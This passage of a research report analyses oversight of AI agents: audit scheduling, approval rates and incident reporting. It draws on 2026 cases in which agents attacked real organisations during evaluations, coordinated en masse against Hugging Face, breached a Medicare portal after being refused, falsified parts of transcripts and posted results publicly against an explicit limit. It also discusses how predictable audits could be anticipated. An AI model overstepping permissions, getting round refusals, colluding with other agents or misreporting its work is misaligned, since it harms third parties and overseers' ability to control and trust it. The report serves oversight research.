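Magnet's approach suits standing grants. A company could list what agents have done under a grant and review the grant again when those actions add up to something the company never meant to allow. It would have to decide whether to keep a list for each grant, orchestrator or customer, since a campaign could use several of each.

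### Attackers that did not adapt

None of the attackers in these tests adapted to the audit schedule. The G-CARB tests used planted instructions in recorded episodes, and the BRA-Audit tests used agents with fixed instructions to cause failure. The two-stage auditor examined recordings, so the attackers could not react to it. Zhang and colleagues leave attackers who know about the monitor to future work. Isak and Dressman assume an attacker who does not adapt and uses a single account. The padding in their test targeted a weakness of the rival detector, but they set it in advance.

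The detection rates are therefore averages over particular attacks and should not be used as worst-case estimates. This matters most for systems that choose audits by a fixed rule. BRA-Audit chooses audits based on the pattern of work and the dates of earlier audits, so an agent that knew both might predict the next audit. For this reason, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by suspicion.

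In BRA-Audit, placing every audit at random instead of at chosen points lowered accuracy on the reasoning questions by 4 percentage points and the score on the research task by 0.08. Placing only some audits at random would probably lower both by less. Random placement might do better against an agent that could predict the chosen points, but the experiment included no such agent.

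## Records of deployed and tested agents in 2026

Researchers supplied the attacks in the experiments on automated checks. During 2026, agents also went beyond their tasks when nobody had asked them to, and developers, a government institute and outside investigators published accounts of these events. Most happened during tests rather than ordinary work, but the accounts include real dates and counts.

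### One evaluation, counted by action, run and model

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times using seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project.

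| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Runs with Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Runs with GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Runs with the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Models | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Unsanctioned actions per run | 19 in 122 | 0.16 |

The 8.2% depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each had kept its own rate, the overall rate would have been 3.4%. A rate per action would be much smaller. If the runs averaged 500 actions, for example, the 19 would be 0.03% of all actions.

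AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. If related actions are grouped into campaigns, the evaluation contained only a handful of events. The usual 95% interval for 10 runs out of 122 is about 4% to 15%, but it assumes that no run influenced another.

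The malicious code did no harm because a maintainer of the project, who had nothing to do with the evaluation, refused it. This counts as prevention, but not by AISI's oversight. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

### Seven hundred agents on one message board

Agents influenced one another far more in an OpenAI evaluation earlier that month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test that were meant to work in isolation. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

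Suppose OpenAI had first run 300 agents one at a time and seen no attacks. Treating the episodes as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the attack rate. Even at that rate, about 12 of 1,200 agents would attack, and the chance of 30 or more attacking would be practically zero. The calculation fails because agents that can communicate don't decide independently. It would also understate the harm, since METR found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone.

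The incident doesn't give a general attack rate either. The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents that had found the message board. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, they would be 3.5% of the total. The 58% would have a margin of error of only 3 percentage points if the agents were independent, but one agent coordinated much of the work. METR took a random sample of 30 agents' records and found that 9 had received assignments that originated with that agent. Even if the intraclass correlation were only 0.1, the 1,200 agents would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. An estimate of how often such attacks begin would count the whole incident as one event.

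Joint activity makes detection easier in one respect, because a random audit of 1% of the 1,200 executions would almost certainly have included an attacker. But an audit only helps if someone examines the executions in time. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

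METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says the report notes every removal important to its conclusions. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so an auditor who relies on such records needs a second source.

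The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to determine whether different instances of a model colluded. Evaluators need to know this to decide whether to count the incident as one event or hundreds.

### A discovery after 54 days

Another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test in June. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it tried to get statistics from a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way in and viewed non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records.

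The Australian government later released its emails and messages about the breach. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time, which puts the breach on 19 June instead of 18 June.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
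| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI identified this breach only after it had happened, and Services Australia did not detect it. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

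The answer also depends on the time limit. OpenAI's detection came too late for a one-month goal of the kind nuclear inspectors use, but it met a three-month goal. The closure of the portal also met the three-month goal, by a few days.

OpenAI knew of the breach for 29 days before Services Australia did, and the portal stayed online during that time. The agency couldn't act on a discovery it hadn't been told about, so in the budget model the value $w$ of discovering this attack was close to zero for the agency until mid-September. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the hearing that the company had since learned to notify others even with partial information. The agency rated the impact as low, so the delay probably did little damage.

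Legal deadlines may not cover such delays. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that a European Union code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report other serious harm. Both periods start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so they would not include the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. This also makes compliance easier for a developer that seldom audits finished work, because incidents it never discovers have no deadline.

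Late audits can be expensive. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have models search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents.

### What the agents had permission to do

To measure a plan-execution gap, an evaluator has to know what somebody approved. The records are often vague about this.

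| Incident | Authorised task | Limit given to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | Solve a challenge on a simulated network | No specific ban on using the internet against real targets |
| Medicare portal | Find information on public medicine spending | The portal refused some requests |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Find a hidden piece of data | No access boundaries, and a statement that there was no internet access |
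| OpenAI's long-running model | Improve a method for training a small language model | Post the results only to Slack |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls Anthropic's case a clear example of an agent acquiring resources without authorisation. But by Anthropic's account, Claude treated the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise. Nobody would have approved access to those systems, but no written limit excluded them, so an auditor comparing Claude's actions with its instructions might have found no violation.

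AISI's open internet access was effectively a standing grant. The institute wanted agents to be able to download tools, and it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Newer agents could do more with the same access, so a standing grant should probably expire whenever a company changes the model that uses it, as well as after a fixed number of episodes.

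OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that a long-running model was given an explicit limit but followed the benchmark's instructions instead and submitted its results to a public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked material was a useful research result, but customer records would have been just as impossible to recall.

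In each of these cases except Anthropic's, an obstacle preceded at least some of the unsanctioned behaviour. The Medicare portal refused requests, and restrictions blocked the public submission. Faulty prompts in some of AISI's runs made it appear that no permitted solution existed. The Hugging Face attack arose from agents' attempts to cheat on tasks that were mostly impossible. An honest plan written at the start would not have mentioned these detours, so a reviewer would have had little to detect. An overseer might do better to review the plan again when an agent gets stuck. Obstacles do not fully explain the behaviour, though, because AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

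OpenAI described a case in which each step could look acceptable alone while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. It paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* likewise recommends checks before actions, during execution and across steps, with the strongest checks where stakes are high or effects are irreversible.

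OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that they caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the misses were of low severity, but it gives neither a detection probability nor a false-alarm rate. It restored limited access. Since past failures like these had shaped the safeguards, the result may overstate how well they work, just as Zhang and colleagues' auditor did best on the runs used to revise its rules. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it timed out, so its low severity rating partly reflects luck.

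### What an approval rate measures

Developers' records of ordinary use show how often people say yes. Anthropic's figure of 3% for rejected permission prompts means that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the rejection rate is

$$r = \pi d + (1-\pi) f.$$

When harmful requests are rare, a reviewer's rejection rate is almost entirely a false-alarm rate and gives almost no information about detection. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who catches every harmful request and wrongly rejects 2.9% of harmless ones has a rejection rate of 3%, as does a reviewer who catches no harmful requests and wrongly rejects 3.0% of harmless ones. The 39% rate at which users reject plans has the same limitation.

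Estimating $d$ requires planting harmful requests, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, about four and a half times the 3% of all prompts that users reject, which suggests some ability to tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones. After 50 or more prompts, the testers' refusal rate was about 5%, only slightly above the users' rate. The comparison is rough because the testers were not working on their own projects.

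The 97% also leaves out every action for which nobody saw a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to permit almost any code. People must therefore have reviewed a much smaller share of actions than an approval rate based on prompts might suggest.

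Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings, perhaps according to the work they were doing, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions.

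In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Approval records after these changes will therefore cover fewer sessions, mostly from people who chose to keep the prompts.

### Reporting rules that assess events one at a time

Harm spread over many episodes also poses a problem for regulators who receive incident reports. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced models. Both laws assess incidents one at a time and, in most cases, require harm to have occurred. SB 53's thresholds include death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property damage.

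None of AISI's 19 actions would come near those thresholds, alone or together. Small incidents can still reveal a dangerous pattern, but only if somebody records them. A rule that requires reports only after serious harm does not capture them.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to group related computer incidents that share a root cause and assess them together. Gomez and colleagues included a similar step in their framework of eight criteria. They applied the framework to ten incidents, escalating five, issuing a lower-level alert for two and discarding three. One of the five was a wave of fake sexual images that peaked at about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole wave would score 4 or 5.

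The paper is inconsistent about that score, because it also states that the wave reached only level 3 in every separate category of harm. The test included no groups of harmless events, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the combining rule would cause. For harm that never stops, Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses. This resembles the tests on running totals in nuclear safeguards and needs a trustworthy baseline for the same reason.

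The number of incidents also depends on how they are combined. California's complaint, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That one incident would become about 700 if each agent were counted separately. OpenAI's total was already above 100 in October when counted by the number of organisations notified.

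These figures can't all measure the same thing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 cases are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

### Missing cases and missing denominators

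Developers decide much of what the public learns. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki, and that the company acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary policy and added six reports from the previous six months. If all six are among the 80 or more cases in the complaint, they account for less than 8% of those cases. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state details of the full set. Anthropic describes three dangerous actions that its automated check stopped inside the company, but these cases don't show how many the check missed.

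Even a complete list of incidents would need a denominator to give a rate. Dividing 80 incidents by a billion runs gives 8 in 100 million, but this low rate means little because the search for incidents was unfinished and many of the runs may have offered no opportunity to do harm.

RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarises a December post in which OpenAI describes using AI agents to look for faults in its models. The results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often the faults occur in real work.

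Outside evaluators may soon get better data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of the four firms, Apollo Research, will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions inside OpenAI. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material (Inc. Russia, 2026).

Reviewed plans hardly appear in any of these records, and the incident accounts concern actions, permissions and late discoveries. To estimate how many harmful executions follow from harmless-looking plans, a company would have to keep each approved plan with the reviewer's decision, the execution and any harm discovered later. It would also have to audit a random sample of unflagged executions, because otherwise the estimate would cover only the harm that was easiest to notice.
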